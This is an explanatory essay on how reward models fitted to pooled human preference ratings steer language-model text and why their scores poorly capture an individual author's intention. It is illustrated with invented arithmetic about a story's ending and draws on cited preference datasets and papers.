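# Reward models trained on human ratings as proxies for an author's intentions

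## What is a reward model, and how does it steer generated text?

A reward model is a program that rates how good a text is, usually with a single number. Developers train it on people's choices between texts, then use its scores to steer a language model, the program that generates the text. The best-known way to do this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common stage in making chat assistants.

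The people who make those choices, the raters, are usually not the people who later ask for a text. Someone who uses a language model to write a story (the author) wants that particular story to do something, and the raters did not know about this intention. For her, the score is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. How well it can serve her depends first on how developers build it and how steering text by it affects the text.

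### A spread of possible texts

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The system draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so if the first token has probability 0.5 and the second has 0.2, the two-token text has probability 0.1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, therefore treat a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. Running the same prompt twice can produce two different stories, and steering the model means changing the probabilities of the stories it might write.

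Suppose an author's story has been moving two estranged sisters towards each other, and she wants to withhold the reunion so that the reader expects it but never gets it. Given her draft, a language model would write a warm reunion with probability 0.5, the withheld reunion with probability 0.4, or a clever twist with probability 0.1. (A real model spreads its probability over an enormous number of endings. These three endings, their probabilities and the scores they receive below are invented to keep the arithmetic short.) Without steering, the author gets the ending she wants 40% of the time.

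### From choices to scores

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two texts for the same prompt and a record of which one a rater preferred. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The rater typically sees both texts side by side and marks a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". The eight-point scale in some early work has no midpoint, so raters can't mark a tie. Developers usually train the model only on which text the rater preferred and discard the strength of the preference.

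Some projects ask raters to rank several texts at once. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, raters ranked 4 to 9 texts per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily, and Lambert reports that a reward model overfits if developers shuffle them in with pairs from other prompts. OpenAI therefore averaged all the pairs from one prompt into a single update.

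A preference pair records only that a rater preferred one text to another. Both texts may be poor, though Lambert notes that a model can still learn from such a pair. The pair does not record the reason for the choice, and it gives no information about endings that nobody generated. Lambert also lists as unsettled whether the person who wrote the prompt should judge the answers. Having someone else judge them may guard against rewarding flattery, but it leaves the rater with only the prompt to go by, which matters a good deal if the author left her purpose out of it.

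To get from choices to numbers, most developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of a text is e raised to its score r, this becomes

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The last expression is the logistic function of the score difference, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

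Suppose the three endings score 1 for the warm reunion, 0 for the withheld one, and 2 for the twist. The model then predicts that raters would pick the warm reunion over the withheld one 73% of the time, and the twist over the withheld one 88% of the time. So although the author's choice, the withheld reunion, has the lowest score, raters would still prefer it to the warm one in more than a quarter of judgements. Raters disagree, but a pooled reward model treats all their judgements as if they came from one person, so the score can't show whether that quarter reflects carelessness or the firm taste of a minority.

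Bradley and Terry's formula assumes that people's preferences follow a consistent order. Each text gets one score, so if A scores above B and B above C, A must score above C. When the comparison is complicated, though, people may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's RLHF Book course gives this as a reason not to take the formula too literally. The formula is still used because it works well enough in practice.

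Training fits the scores to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood, which means looking for the scores under which those choices were most probable. For each pair the quantity to reduce, the loss, is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ is the logistic function. If the model already puts the chosen text ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31. A tie costs 0.69. If the model has the rejected text ahead by 1, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores harder in the right direction. The push does not go on for ever when raters split. Suppose that 73 out of 100 judgements favour the warm reunion over the withheld one: the average loss is then lowest at a gap of almost exactly 1, because a wider gap would cost more on the 27 contrary judgements than it saved on the 73.

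The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores for that prompt. Adding 100 to the score of every ending of the sisters' story would not change the gaps between scores, the predicted choices or the loss. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two scoring functions predict the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. A story ending with a score of 2 is therefore not necessarily better than a cover letter with a score of 1, and a negative score is not necessarily a bad mark. In one test in the online post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a reward model gave the answer "I don't know" a score of −7.19, which can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of other answers to the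 same question. To compare several reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) first shifted each model's scores so that the unsteered language model's average score was zero.

### A number or a verdict

The usual reward model is a language model with a different last layer. In an ordinary language model, that layer produces tens of thousands of numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary. The developer replaces it with a layer that produces one number, read at the last token of the text, and then trains the whole model on preference pairs with the loss above. Lambert says training normally takes one pass through the data, since more passes tend to cause overfitting. The result is called a scalar reward model, and it outputs a score without an explanation.

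A generative reward model writes its judgement in words. The simplest version requires no extra training. The developer gives a general-purpose language model the prompt, both texts and a page of instructions. One widely copied set of instructions, which Lambert reprints, tells the model to judge the texts impartially on qualities such as relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity, and to ignore their length and the order in which they appear. The model must explain its comparison and then answer A, B or tie. The instructions also tell it to consider which text better follows the user's instructions, so the judgement can reflect the author's aim to the extent that she stated it in her request.

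Other generative models are trained, again on the raters' choices. In the common recipe, as described in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025), the model reads the prompt and the two texts, reasons, picks one, and receives a reward when its pick agrees with the human label. This recipe does not use the logistic formula. One weakness is that a model can make the right pick for a bad reason, such as length, and then write a plausible criterion to justify it.

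Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, try to close that gap by making the model reason in a set order. The model first lists the differences between the two texts and marks each as material or immaterial. It then turns the material differences into criteria, judges both texts on each criterion, and names a winner. During training, the model gets no reward for picking the wrong winner. When it picks the right one, its reward is higher the more closely its differences and criteria match a reference list. A larger model wrote these lists, and the researchers kept only those where its verdict agreed with the human label.

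Chen and colleagues call a difference material only if it affects factual correctness, sound reasoning or an explicit constraint in the prompt. Whether two sisters meet on the last page of a story isn't a matter of fact or logic. It becomes material if the author's prompt asked for the reunion to be withheld, but otherwise the scheme has no obvious place for it.

The evidence on which kind judges better is mixed. Chen and colleagues report an average accuracy over two benchmarks of preference pairs of 81.1% for their larger model, 79.6% for GPT-4o as a prompted judge, and 79.1% for the best scalar model in their table. The differences are small, and the prompted judges date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how well a current model would judge with the same instructions. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models on deliberately varied preferences and found the best balance of accuracy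 and consistency among scalar models, while generative ones got sharply worse on writing tasks. The best model in that test picked the preferred text in only 69.97% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. For fiction, a scalar model therefore looks like the safer choice for now, though neither kind looks strong.

The form of the output also determines what a developer can do with it. "A is better" is enough to choose between drafts, but some ways of steering require a measure of how much better one text is than another. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) describes a hybrid in which one model writes out the reasoning, and a second takes that reasoning and the texts as input and returns a number for each text.

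### Choosing among finished drafts

In *Lecture 2* of his course, Lambert calls best-of-n the simplest way to use a reward model. The system generates n candidate texts, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the language model.

The author's ending has the lowest score, so it is chosen only if all n drafts use it. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, with two drafts and 0.4 to the fourth power, about 2.6%, with four. The twist has the highest score, so it is chosen whenever at least one draft uses it, and its chance rises from 10% with one draft to 34% with four. Only the order of the scores matters. Had they been 1.00, 0.99 and 1.01, the author would have lost her ending just as often, even though such small differences correspond to raters who are nearly indifferent.

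KL divergence is a common measure of how far a method has moved the output. It is the average, over the texts the steered system produces, of the logarithm of the ratio of each text's new probability to its original one. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which assumes that no two drafts tie. This gives about 6 for a thousand drafts and about 10 for sixty thousand, so the divergence grows slowly while the computation needed to generate the drafts grows in proportion to n.

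Developers can also train the language model on the highest-scoring drafts, a procedure called rejection sampling. Lambert describes selecting either the best draft for each prompt or the best drafts across all prompts. The second method compares scores between prompts, but the reward model's training loss does not constrain how those scores compare. Lambert warns that this method can favour easy prompts.

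### Choosing among branches

A system can also use scores while it is generating text. It can generate several possible next passages, score each, and continue from the most promising one, or it can directly adjust the probabilities of the next tokens. Korbak and colleagues group these techniques with discarding unacceptable samples, since they all change how text is generated without changing the underlying language model.

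An ordinary reward model learned from finished texts, so it may give half a story a low score just because it stops in the middle. At a branch, the system needs a prediction of the average score of the endings that could follow. In reinforcement learning, a model that makes this prediction is called a value function, and developers train it on texts generated by the model they are steering. A related model, the process reward model, scores a text step by step, but as Lambert describes it, it depends on labels that mark each step of a piece of reasoning as correct, neutral or incorrect. To label a paragraph of fiction that way, someone would first have to decide what the story is for.

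Suppose the sisters' story can go one of two ways a page before the end. Either both women set out for the same station, which leads to the warm reunion or the twist, or one of them stays at home, which leads to the withheld reunion. The first branch has probability 0.6 and an average final score of (0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.6, about 1.17. The second has an average score of 0. A system that keeps the higher-scoring branch drops the author's ending a page before reaching it. Best-of-n finishes every draft before choosing one, so she could at least ask to see the rejected drafts.

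### Changing the model itself

Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the language model itself. The language model generates texts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring texts become more likely. Without any constraint, the average score is highest when the language model puts all the probability on the top-scoring text, so in the example every story would end with the twist. Korbak and colleagues stress that even a score that captured people's preferences perfectly would produce this collapse, because variety does not raise the average score.

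The standard remedy is a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. Training now maximises

average score − β × KL(steered model, original model)

where β (beta) is a number that the developer sets. It is the price of moving away from the original: a high β keeps the model close to home, and a low β lets it chase the score. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the objective back to control theory, from which researchers on language models adopted it around 2019.

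The best possible solution has a simple exact form:

new probability = original probability × exp(score / β) / Z

exp(x) means e to the power x, and Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible texts, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a line-by-line proof that this formula is the optimum. The proof rewrites the objective as β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the steered model and the formula. The first term is constant, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when the steered model matches the formula.

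Applied to the three endings, it gives:

| Ending | Original probability | Score | Weight, β = 1 | New probability | Weight, β = 0.5 | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm reunion | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 × e¹ = 1.36 | 54% | 0.5 × e² = 3.69 | 39% |
| Withheld reunion | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 × e⁰ = 0.40 | 16% | 0.4 × e⁰ = 0.40 | 4% |
| Clever twist | 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 × e² = 0.74 | 30% | 0.1 × e⁴ = 5.46 | 57% |
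| Sum (Z) | 1.0 | | 2.50 | 100% | 9.55 | 100% |

The author's ending has a score of 0, which multiplies its weight by 1, so the weight stays at 0.40. Its probability falls as the other weights grow, from 16% when the total is 2.50 to 4% when the total is 9.55. Halving β has the same effect as doubling every score. Adding a constant to all three scores doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies every weight and Z by the same factor, which cancels.

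At β = 1, the original model has an average score of 0.70 and no penalty, for a total of 0.70. Writing the twist every time has a score of 2 and a penalty of 2.30, for a total of −0.30. The mixture in the table has a higher total than either, at 0.92. The penalty therefore prevents collapse and keeps some of the original variety, but it does not depend on which part of that variety the author cares about. Only its original probability protects her ending, so a stranger ending that started with a probability of 0.01 would have had very little protection.

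Real training only approximates this optimum, and pushing a model hard towards a high score can eventually make the text worse even by the standard the score is meant to represent. But the fall from 40% to 4% would happen even if training reached the optimum exactly. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between aiming at the wrong distribution and failing to reach the distribution aimed at. The example involves only the first problem, so a better training algorithm would produce the fall to 4% more reliably.

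Training without a separate reward model does not change this either. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the optimum to give the score as β times the logarithm of the ratio of new to original probability, plus an amount that depends only on the prompt. That amount cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so their method, direct preference optimisation, can train the language model on preference pairs in one step. The score is then implicit in the language model's probabilities and is still fitted to the same raters' choices.

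The formula works the same way with any other set of scores. If the author gave 2 to the withheld reunion and 0 to each of the other endings, the weights at β = 1 would be 0.50, 2.96 and 0.10, and the probability of her ending would rise from 40% to 83%.

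## What is an author's intention, and can a single score express it?

In the last calculation, the author scored the endings herself, and the steered model then wrote the one she wanted 83% of the time. This assumed that she has a settled aim and can express it in numbers. An author's intention is what she is trying to make a particular text do. Several other things are similar to an intention, and it is easy to collect data on one of them and mistake it for the intention.

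### Instruction, intention, choice, judgement, liking

Suppose an author gives a system the instruction, "Write the last scene, where the sisters finally have a chance to meet." A fluent reunion would satisfy the instruction, but her intention is to withhold the reunion. The system offers her two drafts, and she clicks on the warm reunion. Her choice reflects its better dialogue, which she plans to reuse. The next morning she rereads the whole story and forms a considered preference for the other draft, which is clumsy but has the right ending. She still likes the warm one more because it made her cry.

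The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, draws most of these lines. He asks what an AI system should follow, and separates a person's instructions, her expressed intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, and the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed. (His list goes on to her interests and to moral values, which matter more for a system that runs someone's affairs than for the last page of a story.)

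Instructions fail when a system takes them too literally. King Midas got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. Gabriel says a system may need to understand the culture, institutions and practices that give words their implied meaning in order to infer the intention behind an instruction. Behaviour is also a poor guide to intention, because many different aims could explain the same act. When the author clicks on the warm reunion, they may like its tenderness, prefer its dialogue or want a shorter scene.

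Gabriel adds that intentions can be based on a mistake. An editor might be right to tell the author that withholding the reunion spoils her story, but that would not justify software in writing the reunion anyway.

Gabriel's list does not include liking. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers use "preference" to mean being disposed to choose one option, liking it more, or judging it better all things considered. They call preference a thin concept because it ranks one option above another without including the reason.

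A preference pair usually records none of the author's five, since the rater is someone else. It doesn't quite record the rater's own liking either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe raters' verdicts as judgements of "goodness-of-a-kind". The developer asks how well a text follows the instructions, or how helpful it is, and the rater answers that question. A rater who cried at the warm reunion could still mark it down. This makes the data more useful than a popularity poll, but the rater is judging what makes a good final scene in answer to this prompt, and the author wants to know which scene is right for her story.

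### The missing input

*Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) writes a pooled reward model's score as r(x, y), a function of only the prompt x and the text y. The model has no input for the person who sent the prompt.

A second author might send the same draft and the same instruction but want the sisters to meet. The reward model would give both authors the same scores, and so the same ranking. On the two endings they disagree about, its accuracy over the two authors is exactly 50%, because the ranking can match only one author's intention. Training on more ratings would not change this. A generative reward model that reads only the prompt and the two texts has the same problem, however well it reasons.

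Two people rarely send identical drafts, but a reward model has to give a response the same score for every intention that fits the prompt, whether or not a second author actually holds one of them. Those intentions can include one that the same author held last week.

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) defines the value of a text y as u(i, y), where i is an intention. The prompt specifies i only partly, so the rater has to infer it before judging the text. The paper defines an ideal rater as one who averages the value over all the intentions that might lie behind the prompt.

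Suppose 70% of the people who might send this prompt want the reunion and 30% want it withheld, and each gives 2 to the ending she wants and 0 to the other. The average scores are 1.4 for the reunion and 0.6 for the withheld ending. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap of 0.8 implies a mild preference, with the reunion winning 69 times in 100. But each author's own scores differ by 2, which implies a strong preference, with her chosen ending winning 88 times in 100, and 30% of the authors prefer the withheld ending.

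Pitis and colleagues also derive a limit on the error for an author with one definite aim:

error ≤ |true gap − gap predicted from her aim| + |gap predicted from her aim − gap predicted from the guessed aim|

The gap is the withheld ending's score minus the reunion's. The author's true gap is 2. Given her aim, the model would predict 1.5, but it infers the usual aim instead and predicts −2. Misjudging the endings for her aim contributes 0.5 to the error, and inferring the wrong aim contributes 3.5, for a total of 4. Training the model to judge endings better for a known aim would not reduce this error if the model still inferred the wrong aim.

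### Stating the aim in the prompt

The first author could state what she wants in the prompt. If she adds "they must not meet", her prompt differs from the second author's, so the scores can differ. The argument about the missing input then applies only to what she leaves out of the prompt.

A small change to a prompt can change a reward model's score, though not necessarily for a reason that anyone would endorse. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) used the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B to score identical responses under pairs of prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute, so any difference in score had to come from the prompt. The model gave systematically higher scores under the white and male versions.

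Pitis and colleagues built datasets of more than 20,000 examples to test whether added context moves the score in the right direction. For each pair of texts, one context makes the first text better and another makes the second better, so a model that ignored the context would do no better than chance. In one example, the task is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Under one criterion the better essay uses verified facts about nutrition and history, and under the other it considers the effect on the food industry.

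Existing models benefited from the context but sometimes didn't make full use of it. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on such examples beat GPT-4 Turbo and the much larger Llama 3 70B. Specific criteria helped most, followed by descriptions of a scenario, then a general profile of the user.

Those models date from 2024, and current ones probably follow a stated aim better. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the test's examples, and the researchers deliberately kept them easy to judge once the context was known. "Keep the sisters apart" is a similarly easy aim to judge. But an author who wants the reader to feel cheated and then, a paragraph later, relieved may find that no short criterion identifies the drafts that succeed. Some reward models, such as the one *RewardAnything* (2025) describes, take written principles as a separate input, but someone still has to write them.

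Pitis and colleagues mention an extreme case in which the added context names the preferred text. Judging is then trivial, but supplying the context amounts to writing the text. In less extreme cases, the author leaves something open, and how much they leave open matters.

### How much of the text did the author decide?

Kreminski (2024) argues in *The Dearth of the Author in AI-Supported Writing* that a 1,500-word piece results from at least 1,500 decisions. Grammar forces a few of them, but choices of character, order and tone usually add more. Until recently, an author could not make a text longer without deciding which words to add. Now she can use a tool like ChatGPT to turn one sentence into a whole story, so her intention is spread thinly over it. Kreminski calls this problem the dearth of the author. The tool makes the remaining decisions by approximating probable choices that, in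 Kreminski's words, "a certain set of raters might also score well".

In *Endless Forms Most Similar*, Kreminski makes a longer version of the argument in terms of information. The model is a fixed store of patterns from its training data, and only the prompt and the random seed (the number that starts the random draws) change between runs. Everything else in the output has to come from the model. If a thousand people ask for a story about a cat pirate, they get stories with similar structures, characters and tropes, because the request is far too short to specify anything else.

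Kreminski backs this with a formal limit on how complex an output the model and prompt can produce together. That limit seems too loose to support the argument much, since a large model already holds far more information than any story. The stronger part of the argument concerns where the information came from. The argument also implies that people who delegate more decisions will feel less ownership of the result. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) cites earlier work consistent with this, in which people could feel that a text was less theirs even when they had requested it and made the final decisions. However, a feeling of ownership is only indirect evidence of how much a person decided.

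One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and a choice among n equally likely options conveys log₂ n bits. So one comparison between two drafts conveys at most 1 bit, and a choice among 16 equally likely candidates conveys 4. A predictable choice conveys less. If an observer can already predict with 73% confidence which draft she will pick, her pick conveys 0.84 bits on average. A ranking of nine texts yields 36 pairs but conveys at most 18.5 bits, because nine texts have only 362,880 possible orders.

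If each of Kreminski's 1,500 decisions was between two equally likely options, which is a very conservative assumption, the story holds 1,500 bits of information. An author who picks one draft out of 16 supplies 4 of those bits, or less than 0.3%, and would need 375 such picks to supply them all.

She can control more of what matters than the 0.3% figure suggests. The model writes her withheld reunion 40% of the time, so selecting that ending takes only about 1.3 bits. If the drafts include it, one pick can settle the thing she cares about most. But she can only pick from what the system offers. An ending with a probability of 1% will be absent from all 16 drafts about 85% of the time, whereas she could ask for it in a sentence. Words generally convey more information than picks. One word chosen from 1,024 equally likely words conveys 10 bits, while two picks from 16 drafts convey at most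 8.

A reward model's training set may contain hundreds of thousands of comparisons, and therefore many bits of information. But those comparisons record what raters thought of texts written for other prompts, so they don't settle whether the two sisters in this story should meet.

### What a few words can settle

Counting bits this way understates how much a short prompt can specify, because a writer and a model can share conventions that let a few words settle a great deal. *Collage is the New Writing* (2024) compares prompting with the clipped fragments of German Expressionist writing, since both use few words and rely on associations from earlier exposure to fill in the rest. An author who asks for a sonnet has settled the number of lines and probably the metre with one word. In Kreminski's accounting, most of that information comes from the model, but the author knew what she was asking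 for. Long before language models, nearly all sonnet writers used a form they had not invented.

This seems right wherever she wants what the convention supplies, or doesn't care. Many of the 1,500 decisions are like that, and she may be glad to hand them over. Kreminski's definition of intention includes whatever leads an artist to accept a work as fit to show to an audience, so reading a draft and approving it expresses some of her intention, though a yes to a whole draft gives at most one bit of information.

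The rejoinder is weaker where she departs from convention. "Estranged sisters, last scene" suggests a reunion. Her ending depends on the reader expecting one, but she needs the model to write something else. She has to tell it so explicitly, and if she forgets, it will follow convention and write the scene she was trying to avoid.

### Aims that form during the drafting

The author often can't yet say what she wants. Kreminski separates intentions that an author has but hasn't expressed from intentions she is still uncertain about, and argues that the second kind is normal early on. Gabriel makes a related point in a footnote, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions belong to plans that are typically partial and that people fill in later. The author may have begun with two sisters, a station and a sense of something unfinished, and discovered that the reunion had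 to fail only when she read a draft in which it succeeded.

If so, the bit count leaves out a benefit of comparisons. Looking at two drafts helped her form an aim, apart from the information her choice gave the system.

The same process makes the aim hard to score. Suppose she prefers the warm reunion on Monday and, after more work, the withheld one on Friday. A reward model trained on both choices gets the lowest loss by giving the two endings equal scores, which amounts to predicting that she is indifferent, even though she was firm on both days. Fitting a reward model to her in particular would supply the missing input, but her aim would still change.

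One could use only the author's later choice, arguing that she was better informed by then. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this when a person has learned more about what she wanted all along. They doubt that it applies when her values themselves have changed, because the new preference is then no better informed than the old one. This doubt applies to an author who decides halfway through that the story is really about the mother, since she has not corrected an error.

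The software may also change the aim it is supposed to serve. Kreminski warns that an author who accepts the first story, or bends her idea to fit it, may lose most of what she wanted to express. A system that inferred her aim from her first few choices and steered by it could make this worse by feeding its guess back to her. Kreminski presents this as a possibility that needs research and does not measure how often it happens.

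### One number

Suppose an author has finished drafting and her aim no longer changes. If she can rank all the finished candidates without contradicting herself, one number per text is enough to record the ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people can't always do this, because two options are sometimes good in such different ways that neither is better and they aren't equal either. The researchers call this a preferential gap.

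An author may be torn between two endings, one truer to the elder sister and the other with a better last line. If she thought them exactly equal, fixing one clumsy word in the first should make her prefer it, but she may still be just as torn. No pair of scores can represent that state, because equal scores stop being equal as soon as one of them rises.

A single score also leaves out her reasons. She might reject the reunion because it comes too easily or because it comes too early, and she would rank the next batch of drafts differently depending on which reason she had.

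Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still think single scores are reasonable in narrow settings where people willingly trade one value against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. An author choosing among five versions of a paragraph seems to be in such a setting, but much less so when deciding what the story is about.

They also observe that a reward which adds up scores step by step cannot easily express narrative coherence. A reward model that scores the complete story avoids this problem, but one that scores a chapter or a branch avoids it only if its input includes enough of the rest. So a number can record an author's verdict on a given set of texts at a given moment, if she has reached one, but it poorly predicts her verdict on the next set.

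### Does the author's intention matter at all?

Some critics would say that none of this is relevant to whether the story is good. W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued in "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946) that critics should not judge a literary work by what its author meant to do. If a poet succeeded, they reasoned, the poem itself shows what he was trying to do, and if he failed, the critic has to go outside the poem to find out. Roland Barthes similarly argued in "The Death of the Author" that an author's intentions should not limit how readers understand a text. Matějková and Ircing apply his argument to writing with language models in *The Author was Killed by an AI*.

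One can accept both claims and still ask who controls the writing. Wimsatt and Beardsley wrote about how to judge a finished poem, but the last page of the sisters' story is unwritten, and someone or something has to decide what goes on it. If readers later find the withheld reunion unsatisfying, that may count against the story, but it does not show that its author asked for a different ending.

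Wimsatt and Beardsley also objected, in "The Affective Fallacy" (1949), to judging a poem by its effects on readers, so their position gives no obvious support to a crowd's scores. A critic who ignores the author's intention still reads a particular ending, and if the author did not choose that ending, it came from the model's defaults and the raters' scores.

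## Whose judgement does a model trained on pooled ratings represent?

A pooled reward model has no input that identifies the person who asked for a text, so its scores reflect other people's judgement. Whose judgement they reflect depends on which raters the developer hired and how training handles disagreements among them.

### The raters behind InstructGPT

For InstructGPT, a well-documented early case, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers chose them. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked texts, and the researchers looked for people whose answers matched their own about 75% of the time or more. The pool therefore leaned towards the researchers' judgement before the rating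 began. Among the 19 contractors who later answered an anonymous survey, the largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%), and three quarters were under 35.

These contractors agreed with each other about which text was better 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A separate group, which took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, so screening can't fully explain the agreement.

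The rate at which raters agree also limits how often any single verdict can match an individual rater's. Leaving ties aside, if every pair of texts splits the raters in the same proportion, an agreement rate of 72.6% means that 84% of raters prefer one text and 16% the other. A model that always chose the majority's preference would then match an individual rater 84% of the time. If raters were instead unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the same model would match them only 73% of the time. The true limit lies between these two figures.

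Ouyang and colleagues write that their model is aligned to the preferences of several groups, including the contractors who rated its outputs. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, so the ratings also reflect their own preferences. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, and those customers came largely from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences, and they say that no system can be aligned to everyone's preferences at once.

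Contractors put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the change in instructions could lead the same person to rank the same two texts differently. For borderline cases, the evaluation instructions told contractors to ask which output they would rather receive "from a customer assistant who is trying to help". That test suits a refund email but is a poor fit for a story whose author wants to frustrate the reader, and the paper's sample prompts do include a request for a short story.

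Contractors skipped prompts whose task was very unclear. For the rest, Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor could infer a different intention from the one the user had. To save money, they usually had only one contractor judge each comparison, so most of the data can't be used to find where a second contractor would have disagreed.

### Datasets that record who judged

Later projects recruited more people and recorded who made each judgement. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries. Each participant first filled in a survey about themselves and what they want from a language model. They then held six conversations with models: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial where they live. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each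 answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines about what counts as a good answer, so these ratings are closer to personal liking than the InstructGPT rankings are.

Most participants in the survey agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average importance ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They agreed much less about creativity, diversity and values. Their ratings of how important it is for a model to align with their values varied widely around an average of 54.

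Kirk and colleagues also asked how many people a single model could satisfy. In the US sample, when the most popular of 21 models was among the opening answers, participants picked it 45% of the time, while a random pick from four would give 25%. They therefore chose a different model more often than not. Strong differences in taste could explain this, but participants may also have chosen on a whim or because the favourite handled that particular question badly. The models' rankings also varied with participants' region, but they were unstable across random samples of 100 participants too, so some of the regional variation may be noise.

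PRISM has two limits here. The researchers told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, which leaves little room for a story. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so different people rarely judged the same texts.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset that addresses the lack of overlap. Its raters, who live in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, chose among four answers at a time. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can see how a group divides over the same texts. The dataset also has more judgements per person, which makes it useful for testing models fitted to individuals.

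| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per rater | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Written feedback | On the whole conversation | On individual choices, for 44% of comparisons |

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts. The answers to each prompt included two that leaned towards opposite values, such as secular and traditional, and one that balanced them. Preferences varied widely within every country, although the most common position was near the middle.

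The survey was built to bring out differences in values, so it doesn't show how often people disagree about ordinary pairs of texts. Some of the spread must also be chance, because each person's position on a value dimension is an average over roughly seven choices, if the prompts divided evenly. Someone picking at random among the three answers would typically land about 0.15 from the middle on a scale from 0 to 1.

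Ratings also depend on which answers raters get to see. Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models answer the same prompts in English, and all of them leaned towards secular values and self-expression. When the researchers drew four answers from one model, as a developer collecting ratings might, 60–80% of the sets contained no answer reflecting the less favoured values. A rater who would have preferred such an answer must choose another, and the dataset records that choice as their preference.

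Asking a model to write four answers that represent diverse values raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned models to favour a given value, using either ordinary or diverse sets, with GPT-4o in place of human raters. Models trained on ordinary sets had win rates close to chance against the originals, compared with around 70–90% for those trained on diverse sets.

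A pooled score therefore represents the raters' judgement of the text a language model happened to write, and they may never have seen a last scene in which the sisters' reunion fails.

### A preference that nobody holds

Suppose the author has two drafts of an opening. Draft A begins with the quarrel that separated the sisters, and draft B begins years later with a table laid for one. Among the raters, 60% favour A by 2 points and 40% favour B by 4.

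Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters in the larger group pick A 88.1% of the time, and raters in the smaller group pick it 1.8% of the time. The share of pooled judgements that favour A is therefore

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 0.536

Training fits the score gap that predicts this share, which is log(0.536 / 0.464), or 0.14 points in favour of A. No rater holds this slight preference for A. It also differs from the raters' average gap, which is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4 and favours B.

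The fitted gap and the average gap have opposite signs because raters' choices give little information about how strong their preferences are. A rater who favours B by 4 points already picks it 98% of the time, so a stronger preference could barely raise that figure. If the smaller group favoured B by 40 points instead of 4, the share for A would fall only from 0.536 to 0.528.

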